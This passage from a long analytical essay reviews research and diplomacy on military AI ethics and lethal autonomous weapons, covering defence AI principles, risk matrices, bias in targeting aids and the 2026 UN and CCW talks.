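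The principle of just and transparent systems and processes forbids undue discrimination and breaches of just war theory. It calls for explainable systems, records of who built and trained them, and ethical audits. Independent bodies should scrutinise suppliers, in secret if necessary, and answer to the public for their assessments. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had avoided the word "fairness" in its own principles, arguing that fights should not be fair. Taddeo and colleagues use the word "just" deliberately, replying that wanting an advantage over an enemy does not excuse unjust conduct, which armies already punish.

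The 2021 paper accepts both the chain of command and faultless responsibility as ways to assign moral responsibility to humans. Taddeo and Blanchard judged both inadequate a year later. The paper's version of the chain of command already resembles the moral gambit, because decision-makers who understand a system's risks and choose to use it are responsible even for outcomes they could not predict. Unlike in the gambit, they bear this responsibility because of their position.

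Meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a person who understands the system supervises it and can unplug it in time. At most, it requires the people in charge to have technical, legal and ethical training, so that they do more than approve the system's output automatically. The principle rules out "fire and forget" uses, which limits cyber operations. IBM's prototype malware DeepLocker, for example, uses a neural network to pick its target and stays disguised until it reaches it. An agency that released something similar with no means of stopping it would breach the principle, however precise the malware was.

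The last principle, reliable AI systems, requires testing before deployment and monitoring throughout it. One way to monitor a system is to compare its behaviour with the output of a baseline model.

### Who turns a principle into a requirement?

Taddeo and colleagues warn against following their principles like an algorithm, which leaves a procurement officer with little idea of what to demand from a supplier. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) cite a 2018 experiment with software developers and students, in which the answers of those who had read a code of ethics did not differ significantly from the answers of those who had not. Official guidance has not solved this problem. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks project staff whether they have "clearly defined tasks" but gives no criteria for clarity, so the staff have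 to make the ethical judgement themselves, often without the expertise.

Blanchard and colleagues list five choices that shape the result before anyone applies an ethical principle: how to divide a system's life cycle into stages, whom to involve, what accountability is for, how to audit, and how to make systems and processes transparent. External auditors are more impartial, since an organisation that audits itself has little claim to trust, but internal auditors usually know more about how the system should work. Blanchard and colleagues say the choice between them should depend partly on risk. An internal audit is probably enough for software that orders uniforms. Target-recognition software needs external auditors much more, but it is also where secrecy is most likely to exclude them. Blanchard and colleagues leave that problem to further research.

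In the companion paper, *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024), Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas propose that an independent ethics board make these choices. Its members would come from defence institutions, civil society, technology suppliers and non-governmental organisations such as the ICRC. The board would work in three steps.

1. It models the system's life, for example as procurement, design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement, and notes which ethical risks arise at each stage and who is accountable for them.
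2. It interprets each principle by its purpose, as some courts interpret constitutions, and derives requirements that a project must meet before it moves to the next stage.
3. It decides which principle prevails when two conflict. If one system is more robust and another more transparent, the board states the conditions under which robustness or transparency comes first.

The third step depends on the purpose of use. An opaque supplier may leave a responsibility gap in either a logistics system or a weapon, but the consequences are far worse with the weapon, so the board should tolerate much less opacity there.

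Taddeo and colleagues apply the method to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), a policy intended to provide a clear framework for adopting AI ethically. One of its principles, human-centricity, requires the ministry to assess a system's effects on people, including the targets of military action. Taddeo and colleagues derive four sample requirements for the procurement stage: an analysis of ethical risks and a plan to mitigate them, a cost-benefit analysis showing that any breach of rights is proportionate, evidence that the system is more sustainable than the alternatives, and proof that the supplier shares information when needed.

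They call these requirements hypothetical, since no such board drew them up. The requirements are nearly as open-ended as the Pentagon's questions. For example, a supplier must show that a breach of rights is proportionate, but the requirement does not settle what counts as proportionate. The improvement is that the board, rather than the project manager, judges whether the answer is good enough. The board's independence is therefore vital, and it would not be very independent if the ministry could appoint and dismiss its members. Taddeo declares membership of the ministry's own Ethics Advisory Board, so the proposal draws on some inside knowledge, but the paper leaves the practical running of the new board to later work.

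Secrecy is an even greater obstacle in intelligence work. Blanchard and Taddeo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis*, had to rely on public information, most of it about American agencies. They sort the ethical problems into five groups, and address their recommendations to the agencies themselves:

- intrusion
- explainability and accountability
- bias
- authoritarianism and political security
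- collaboration and classification

Analysts refine raw data into intelligence in stages, so a bad label at an early stage can distort the conclusions. The benefits of using AI for this work are considerable. One system searched 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites, matching the 90% accuracy of human analysts and working 80 times faster. Blanchard and Taddeo report much more pessimism about predicting what individuals will do, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 people in a population of ten million are planning an attack, and software classifies 99% of people correctly. It would flag 99 of the plotters along with about 100,000 innocent people.

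### Borrowing from climate science

In 2019 the CCW expert group affirmed that risk assessment should be part of designing, testing and deploying weapons with emerging technologies. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Neither statement specifies how to measure the risk or how much understanding is sufficient. Blanchard, Novelli, Floridi and Taddeo try to fill this gap in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which circulated as a preprint in 2024 and appeared in the journal *Digital Society* in 2025.

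It adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Four factors determine the size of a risk. One example is a loitering munition that searches for military trucks near a market town.

*Hazard* is the source of harm, which here includes a target recogniser that may confuse buses with trucks, the size of the warhead, and the distance between the drone and its operators. *Exposure* is whatever lies within reach, including shoppers, friendly troops, a bridge, and the town's groundwater. Blanchard and colleagues also count values such as the principle of distinction as exposed. *Vulnerability* is what makes the exposed people or things easier to harm. For example, some residents may be too poor to leave, and others may depend on medical devices that need electricity. *Response* covers measures that reduce the risk, such as a geofence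 (a software boundary that the drone may not cross), a remote off switch, a limit on flying time, or outside certification.

These factors interact. One malfunction may set off a chain of unintended attacks, and political pressure may push a weapon into service before anyone has tested it properly. Blanchard and colleagues also include the risks of regulation, since overly strict rules could prevent the use of a weapon that would have spared civilians.

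They justify the borrowing by arguing that climate change and autonomous weapons both pose complex, global risks that depend heavily on context. The comparison is weaker where there is an enemy, because an enemy can adapt to a protective measure and a storm can't. For example, an enemy who learns where the geofence runs can park trucks behind it. A measure that counts as a response may therefore be worth much less within days.

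### The risk matrix

The next step is to combine the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Blanchard and colleagues offer this matrix as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
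| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

If an error by the munition would do serious harm and engineers put its likelihood at 0.1, the risk is rated negligible. At 0.3 it would be rated high, with no "low" rating in between.

The engineers' estimate may rest on very little evidence, so Blanchard and colleagues adopt a correction from the risk scholar Terje Aven. Assessors grade the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, medium or weak, based on the data, the assumptions and the agreement among experts. An event in the lowest likelihood band with weak knowledge behind it can then count the same as an event in the next band up with strong knowledge behind it. If the engineers tested the munition only in a desert, their estimate of 0.1 moves up a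 band and the risk rating changes from negligible to high.

This correction is the most useful part of the framework. Wood's defence of autonomous weapons was hard to sustain when nobody could estimate the chance of a disaster, and the correction at least provides a rule for counting that ignorance against the weapon. But the size of the penalty depends on the band in which the weapon starts. Moving up from the lowest band raises the rating for serious harm from negligible to high, while the rating for light harm stays negligible.

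The width of the bands causes a bigger problem. A one-in-a-million chance of serious harm and a 19% chance both count as negligible, while a 21% chance counts as high. The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, to use invented numbers, if "major" means 100 deaths and "light" means one minor injury, a 19% chance of the deaths (19 expected deaths) counts as a low risk, while a 61% chance of the injury counts as a high one.

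Blanchard and colleagues also do not fix whether the likelihood applies to one mission or to a whole campaign. If the chance of serious harm is 0.1 on each mission and the missions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *n* missions is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That gives 0.27 for three missions and 0.65 for ten. The same drone is rated a negligible risk for one flight, a high risk over three and an extreme risk over ten. An army could therefore get a more favourable rating by assessing each flight separately.

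Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge criticism of risk matrices and call theirs a starting point. They suggest fuzzy categories, which let a risk belong partly to two levels, or continuous scales with bands to show uncertainty. Either would make the jump at 0.2 less abrupt, but someone would still have to choose the unit of time.

Subjective scoring is harder to fix. Two regulators could score the same drone 0.19 and 0.21. Blanchard and colleagues warn that developers may stop respecting the rules if such differences look arbitrary, so they propose making the background knowledge explicit. This lets outsiders see why the regulators disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. The grade for knowledge is also a judgement, and the manufacturer will often hold most of the test data.

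### Weighing a principle against a military interest

A rating does not decide whether anyone should accept the risk. That depends on what Blanchard and colleagues call risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will take on in pursuit of its aims. The answer may be that a weapon is broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions, or unacceptable. To reach it they use a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

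W(x,y) = (I(x) × W(x)) / (C(y) × W(y))

Here x is a principle that the weapon threatens, such as distinction, and y is an interest that the weapon serves, such as national security. I(x) is how seriously the weapon interferes with the principle in a specific situation, and the risk rating largely determines it. C(y) is how much satisfying the interest matters in that situation. W(x) and W(y) are the weights the community gives the principle and the interest in the abstract. The result, W(x,y), is the weight of the principle relative to the interest. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours the weapon.

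Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers, partly because people could see them as arbitrary. In an invented example, the interference and both abstract weights are 4. If the military need is 2, the result is (4 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 2, and the principle takes priority if 1 is the break-even point. If the government decides that the need is 16, the result falls to 0.25 and the weapon goes ahead, although nothing about the drone or the town has changed. Taddeo and Blanchard had worried in their earlier work that commanders would too easily judge LAWS necessary, and the formula leaves room for that.

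The formula also counts distinction twice, once among the exposed values that help determine the magnitude of the risk and again as the principle. Blanchard and colleagues admit in a note that appetite and magnitude overlap, though they regard magnitude as more objective.

A more basic objection is that the duty not to attack civilians should not be weighed against other considerations at all. Blanchard and colleagues follow Alexy in holding that legal principles should be realised as far as circumstances allow, and they compare the formula to proportionality in IHL. But proportionality applies only once the target is lawful, and distinction involves no weighing. They answer that a community may sacrifice a principle to some extent but never eliminate it, which is still too permissive for a rule with no exceptions.

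The formula is easier to defend if it weighs only the risk of mistakes. Every weapon carries some chance of hitting the wrong people, and an army that refused any such chance could not fight. A regulator could first exclude weapons that nobody can direct at a lawful target, then weigh the remaining risk of error. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation, takes a similar approach in *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons*. It favours risk-based rules but insists that humans keep control over selecting and engaging targets, whatever the risk score.

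Decision-makers can sometimes compare options without weighting the criteria. Blanchard and colleagues mention in a note that one can ask whether an option is at least as good as another in every respect and better in one. In Wood's example of the command centre, the small drone destroys the same target as the bomb and kills fewer civilians, so it is better on those two counts without anyone having to assign a value to a life. This method cannot show whether either attack is acceptable.

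The framework is also hard to reconcile with Taddeo and Blanchard's view that nobody may take the moral gambit with a lethal weapon, because risk appetite is a way of deciding which gambles to accept. The two positions are compatible if the community sets its tolerance for LAWS at zero, but the formula does not guarantee that, and the paper suggests that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if its actual impact were negligible.

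The relevant community is international and includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum of these groups to settle the community's risk appetite, and they acknowledge that a global community is much harder to define than a national one. They also leave culture and politics to be settled case by case, although these may be what divides governments most. The people who live under the drone bear the interference while the state that launches it benefits, so an average of their risk appetites would be hard to justify to the town. The CCW expert group would be an obvious place to negotiate, but it took years even to agree on what a LAWS is.

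## Bias in military AI and the case for international rules

The error rate behind a risk rating is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on one group of people. A target recogniser can work well on most of a town's residents and still fail on migrant workers or people in wheelchairs. Blanchard and his colleague Laura Bruun address this problem in SIPRI's 2024 paper *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, which defines bias and traces its sources. Bruun and another SIPRI colleague, Marta Bo, wrote the legal analysis that followed in August 2025. It drew on a workshop SIPRI held that February with participants from governments, the ICRC, OpenAI and the data-analysis company Palantir.

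### What counts as bias

Some experts use "bias" neutrally, for any skew in how a system performs. A self-driving car trained in London will drive better there than elsewhere, which is not necessarily a fault. Others reserve the word for unfair treatment of groups of people. Delegates in the talks on military AI have not agreed on a meaning, so they have argued about whether bias can ever be desirable. Blanchard and Bruun propose that states adopt the second meaning and define bias as "systemically skewed performance" that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class.

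The definition depends on "unjustifiably", which Blanchard and Bruun do not define. Most fighters in most wars are men, so a tool that treats men as more likely to be fighters may be more accurate overall while putting civilian men in much more danger. States would still have to decide whether that extra danger is justified. Equal error rates across groups would make a tool fair but not necessarily safe, because it could still mistake many civilians in every group for fighters.

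Bias can start in society, before anyone designs a system. In training data, the male body may be the standard for estimating a weapon's effects, or Western churches the standard for protected buildings. Even accurate data can mislead if an army watched some districts more closely than others. The army will have found and attacked more suspects there, and a model trained on its records will direct the search for suspects to the same places.

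Designers add bias of their own when they label data or choose proxies, which are indirect signs of something they cannot measure. They might use age or gender as a proxy for being a combatant. The army may then use the tool in a setting its designers did not plan for, and a user who assumes software is objective may not notice that it has become less accurate. A threat detector trained in the countryside may do badly in a city. That example fits the neutral sense of bias better than the sense Blanchard and Bruun recommend, since the detector may fail no matter who lives in the city.

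### A wedding that looks like a patrol

Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, mention a system trained to classify groups of armed men as targets, although in some cultures men carry rifles when they hunt or celebrate. In a hypothetical case, an army trains a targeting aid on drone footage from a valley that most civilians have fled. In the footage, 90 of every 100 groups of armed men were fighters, so the tool learns to flag such groups with a score of 90%. The army then moves the tool to a district where people still live. In one month, 100 groups of armed men appear there, of which ten are fighters and 90 are hunters or wedding guests. The tool identifies every rifle correctly and flags all 100 groups with the same score of 90%, but it is now right only 10% of the time.

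An analyst checks each flag before anyone fires. If the analyst rejects two-thirds of the civilian groups and approves all the fighters, the target list will contain 30 groups of civilians and ten of fighters. If the army then records everyone it kills as a fighter and trains the next version on those records, the training data will count the dead civilians as correctly identified fighters.

An army that attacks the wedding guests risks breaching the rule of distinction. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to take constant care to spare civilians. Bruun and Bo think bias causes the most serious legal problems under these duties of precaution. In the example, the army's compliance depends largely on whether the analyst had time to keep the drone overhead until the bride arrived.

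Bias can also lead an AI tool to undercount the bystanders near a target. If people in wheelchairs hardly appear in its training data, the tool may miss them, and the commander will judge proportionality from a number that is too low. A further rule, against "adverse distinction", prohibits discrimination based on, for example, race, religion or sex. It clearly protects people whom an army holds in its power, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to targeting.

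Bruun and Bo's two main remedies are more representative data and human judgement. They warn that collecting data about a particular population requires more surveillance of that population. In the wedding case, better data would lower the tool's score from 90% to about 10%. The analyst would then know not to rely on the tool, but it still could not tell a hunter from a fighter if the two look alike from the air.

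An autonomous weapon has no analyst to check each target, so people have to use their judgement before they launch it. Bruun and Bo would confine such weapons to situations that do not depend on assessing human activity or characteristics, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects far from civilians. This limit is close to Wood's mission-by-mission test.

Some campaigners think states concede too much if they only try to mitigate bias. In its *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI*, Reaching Critical Will asks why states do not simply keep AI out of military systems, and maintains that there is no evidence of benefits, "just assertions". That goes too far, given how well software did in the search for Chinese missile sites. But that success is no evidence that software can judge what a group of people is doing, such as whether they are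 holding a wedding.

### Software that only recommends

The targeting aid in the example only recommends targets, so a treaty based on the CCW expert group's 2026 characterisation would not cover it. Critics of the talks worry about this gap. Bruun and Bo point out that a decision aid, unlike an autonomous weapon, harms people only if someone acts on its advice. But this difference may be small when the analyst has little time and trusts the score.

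Blanchard has also worked on this gap. In a June 2025 paper listed by SIPRI, he and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with AI decision-support systems in targeting and recommend policy responses. He returned to the gap that September with Netta Goussac, also of SIPRI, in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They suggest that states may be missing an opportunity to align discussions of autonomous weapons with the UN General Assembly's discussions of military AI. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI explicitly excludes autonomous weapons.

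Merging the talks on autonomous weapons with those on military AI would let diplomats address problems that come from AI itself, including bias, and would make contradictory rules less likely. But governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons fear that a merger would amount to admitting that the CCW talks had failed, and that the treaty would get lost in a larger subject. Blanchard and Goussac do not insist on a merger. They ask states to consider the common risks of AI in decisions to use force when they make policy on autonomous weapons. This modest request would leave the protection of civilians such as the wedding party to separate talks.

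### Ethics without a settled role

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that machines should not have the power to decide who lives and dies, even if they could meet every legal requirement. Blanchard (2024), in *The road less travelled*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, asks why ethics has made so little progress in talks that ethical concerns helped to start. Ethics appears only in the preamble to the expert group's 11 guiding principles of 2019.

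Arms-control negotiators usually turn moral worries into questions of law or security once formal talks begin, so they had little precedent for keeping ethics as a separate topic. The CCW is also a humanitarian law treaty, and the expert group's mandate calls for legal, military and technological expertise but not ethical expertise. For some years delegates discussed ethics under the heading of "meaningful human control", but that phrase has since become much less prominent. Blanchard also blames a misunderstanding of ethics, which many delegates treat as a rival body of rules that might impose extra obligations, when they could use it to reason about what the law should require.

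Blanchard asks states to agree on what ethics is for before they raise it in new forums. One use of ethics is to expose assumptions. The expert group increasingly treats regulation as risk management, and Blanchard observes that this approach already involves a moral position, because it is based on the assumption that states will use the technology and try to improve it. The same is true of the risk framework that Blanchard co-wrote, although that framework allows a community to find a weapon unacceptable.

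The proposal would be more persuasive with an example of a treaty clause that ethical reasoning had changed. Delegates have little time and must produce a text, and "open-ended enquiry" is hard to write into one. Whatever its faults, Heyns's fixed rule is something a government can accept or reject.

### Is the choice only "ban or bust"?

For the 2025 policy paper, Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups and with non-governmental organisations. Officials were privately weighing much more than whether to negotiate a binding treaty, which seemed to be the only choice in the public debate.

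Officials disagreed about when to regulate. Some feared doing so before anyone knew how armies would mostly use these weapons. Others thought there would be no progress until a disaster happened, and cited Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006, which helped bring about the treaty against those weapons two years later. Some officials would accept a political declaration as a step towards a treaty, while others suspected that reluctant governments would sign a declaration and treat the matter as settled. Positions also varied within governments, as foreign ministries tended to stress humanitarian risks and defence ministries military usefulness.

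Blanchard and Goussac recommend that each government consider the whole range of options and be as open as possible about its views. They do not advocate a single solution, but they recommend that any state seeking an instrument, binding or not, build on the expert group's rolling text, the draft that its chair revised from session to session. By September 2025, 39 treaty members and three observer states had called the draft a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate. The Dutch foreign ministry helped to fund the policy paper, and the group's chair is a Dutch ambassador, but the advice is still sensible because starting again would take years.

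Blanchard took the argument to a wider audience in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, a 2026 opinion piece for the news site Transformer. Blanchard argues that the "ban or bust" debate hides how much governments agree on. Governments would have to air their views honestly to find out whether this is true, and Blanchard admits that doing so could reveal so many differences that agreement becomes harder.

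Officials spoke frankly to Blanchard and Goussac because the interviews were confidential, which makes the call for transparency awkward. A government that wants a treaty weakens its bargaining position if it publicly reveals that it would settle for a declaration. Blanchard recognises that withholding such information is a normal part of negotiating, but he offers governments little reason to disclose it.

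### Two tiers

Many governments already agree on a two-tier approach to regulating autonomous weapons. The top tier prohibits the types and uses that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the lower tier sets limits and requirements for the rest. Blanchard and Goussac note that the approach is common in arms control and can serve either to restate existing law or to create new law. This helps explain its appeal, since a government can support the approach without supporting any new obligations.

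The main disagreement is about which weapons belong in the top tier, which would be banned. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a ban on weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully. A ban on weapons that no one could use lawfully anyway would change little. One official told Blanchard and Goussac that a prohibition on "non-existent" weapons would be unacceptable. The ICRC would prohibit much more. Its ban would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those designed or used to apply force against people, and it would strictly restrict the rest.

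Taddeo and Blanchard concluded in 2022 that deploying lethal autonomous weapons was morally unacceptable, which would put all of them in the top tier of the two-tier approach, much as the ICRC wants. Blanchard's later policy paper with Goussac describes that approach without endorsing it or saying which weapons to ban, so it doesn't show what he would now prohibit. The two works are compatible, because the first is a moral argument and the second is a guide for diplomats who disagree.

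### What states decided in 2026

Pressure for a treaty grew during the year. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, saw some momentum but warned that individual great powers could still block decisions. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a binding instrument. The expert group adopted its report in September, and in October 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

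Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva in November, launch negotiations on binding rules. In a video message quoted by Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Guterres urged delegates towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing anyone to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

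Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The outcome partly supports Blanchard, since states did find an option between a ban and the end of the talks. But Blanchard had written that they would vote on what to do next. The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority could not have launched negotiations, however openly everyone had spoken. Russia's position was already known. Greater openness may help the countries that want rules to agree among themselves, but it does not win over a country that understands the proposal and rejects it.

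### Existing law, or a treaty elsewhere

Some governments believe that existing law is enough and only needs explaining. In 2022 the UK proposed guidance on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Goussac compare this to the expert manuals on war at sea and cyber warfare. A manual can be detailed, and armies may find it easier to use than a treaty full of compromises. It also avoids the risk that a new treaty could leave different countries bound by different rules in the same war, which none of the officials interviewed mentioned. But a manual creates no obligations, and some officials worried that it would reflect only the practice of the global North. Explaining the law also works best where governments already agree on what it means, and they don't agree on how much human judgement it requires. Blanchard argues that law alone cannot settle the human role in the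 use of force.

Campaigners reply that willing countries should go ahead without the rest. Article 36's *Next Steps towards Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians even if not all states join. Governments and activists did this with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, negotiating treaties on both outside the UN. Britain's support for the draft treaty on cluster munitions helped win over other countries with stockpiles.

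Many officials SIPRI interviewed thought a rule needed the support of the countries most likely to build these weapons, such as China, India, Russia and the United States. Others objected that countries with a poor record on humanitarian law should not have so much influence over the rule. The mine treaty shows that a ban can also weaken when members leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine cited security concerns when they announced they were leaving it. Their decisions suggest that a treaty without Russia would be hardest to keep where war with Russia seemed most likely, though they do not show that the mine treaty failed, since it restrained these countries for years.

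The General Assembly is another route to international rules. It includes nearly every country, can decide by majority and can discuss human rights and security, which the CCW mostly leaves aside. Blanchard and Goussac found officials reluctant to start anything there before the expert group's mandate ended in 2026, for fear of prejudging its work. The extension to 2028 gives cautious governments a reason to wait again. If they do, the extension will also delay the alternatives to the Geneva talks.

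### Practice without a treaty

Armies can change how they design and use AI without waiting for international rules. In September 2025 the AutoPractices project, based at the University of Southern Denmark, published its *Map of Practices*. SIPRI, which collaborated on the map, says Blanchard "contributed significantly", although SIPRI's publication list names the university's Center for War Studies as the author. The map draws on surveys, interviews and workshops and sorts existing practices into eight themes, including keeping humans in control of decisions and able to intervene, training users, testing systems and assessing risks throughout a system's life.

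Blanchard presented the toolkit developed from the map at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which Spain hosted on 4–5 February 2026. SIPRI describes it as practical guidance for policymakers, developers and users on keeping human agency over the use of force. This guidance would be directly relevant to the wedding example, where the analyst needed time, training and permission to distrust a score of 90%. The toolkit applies to AI-enabled systems generally, so it avoids the gap in the CCW's text, but it is not legally binding.

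Governments seem to be getting less willing to make even voluntary commitments. More than 60 countries signed the REAIM summit's declaration in 2024, but only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the next one, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. That is a problem for Blanchard's incremental approach, which depends on governments being more willing to sign a declaration than a treaty.
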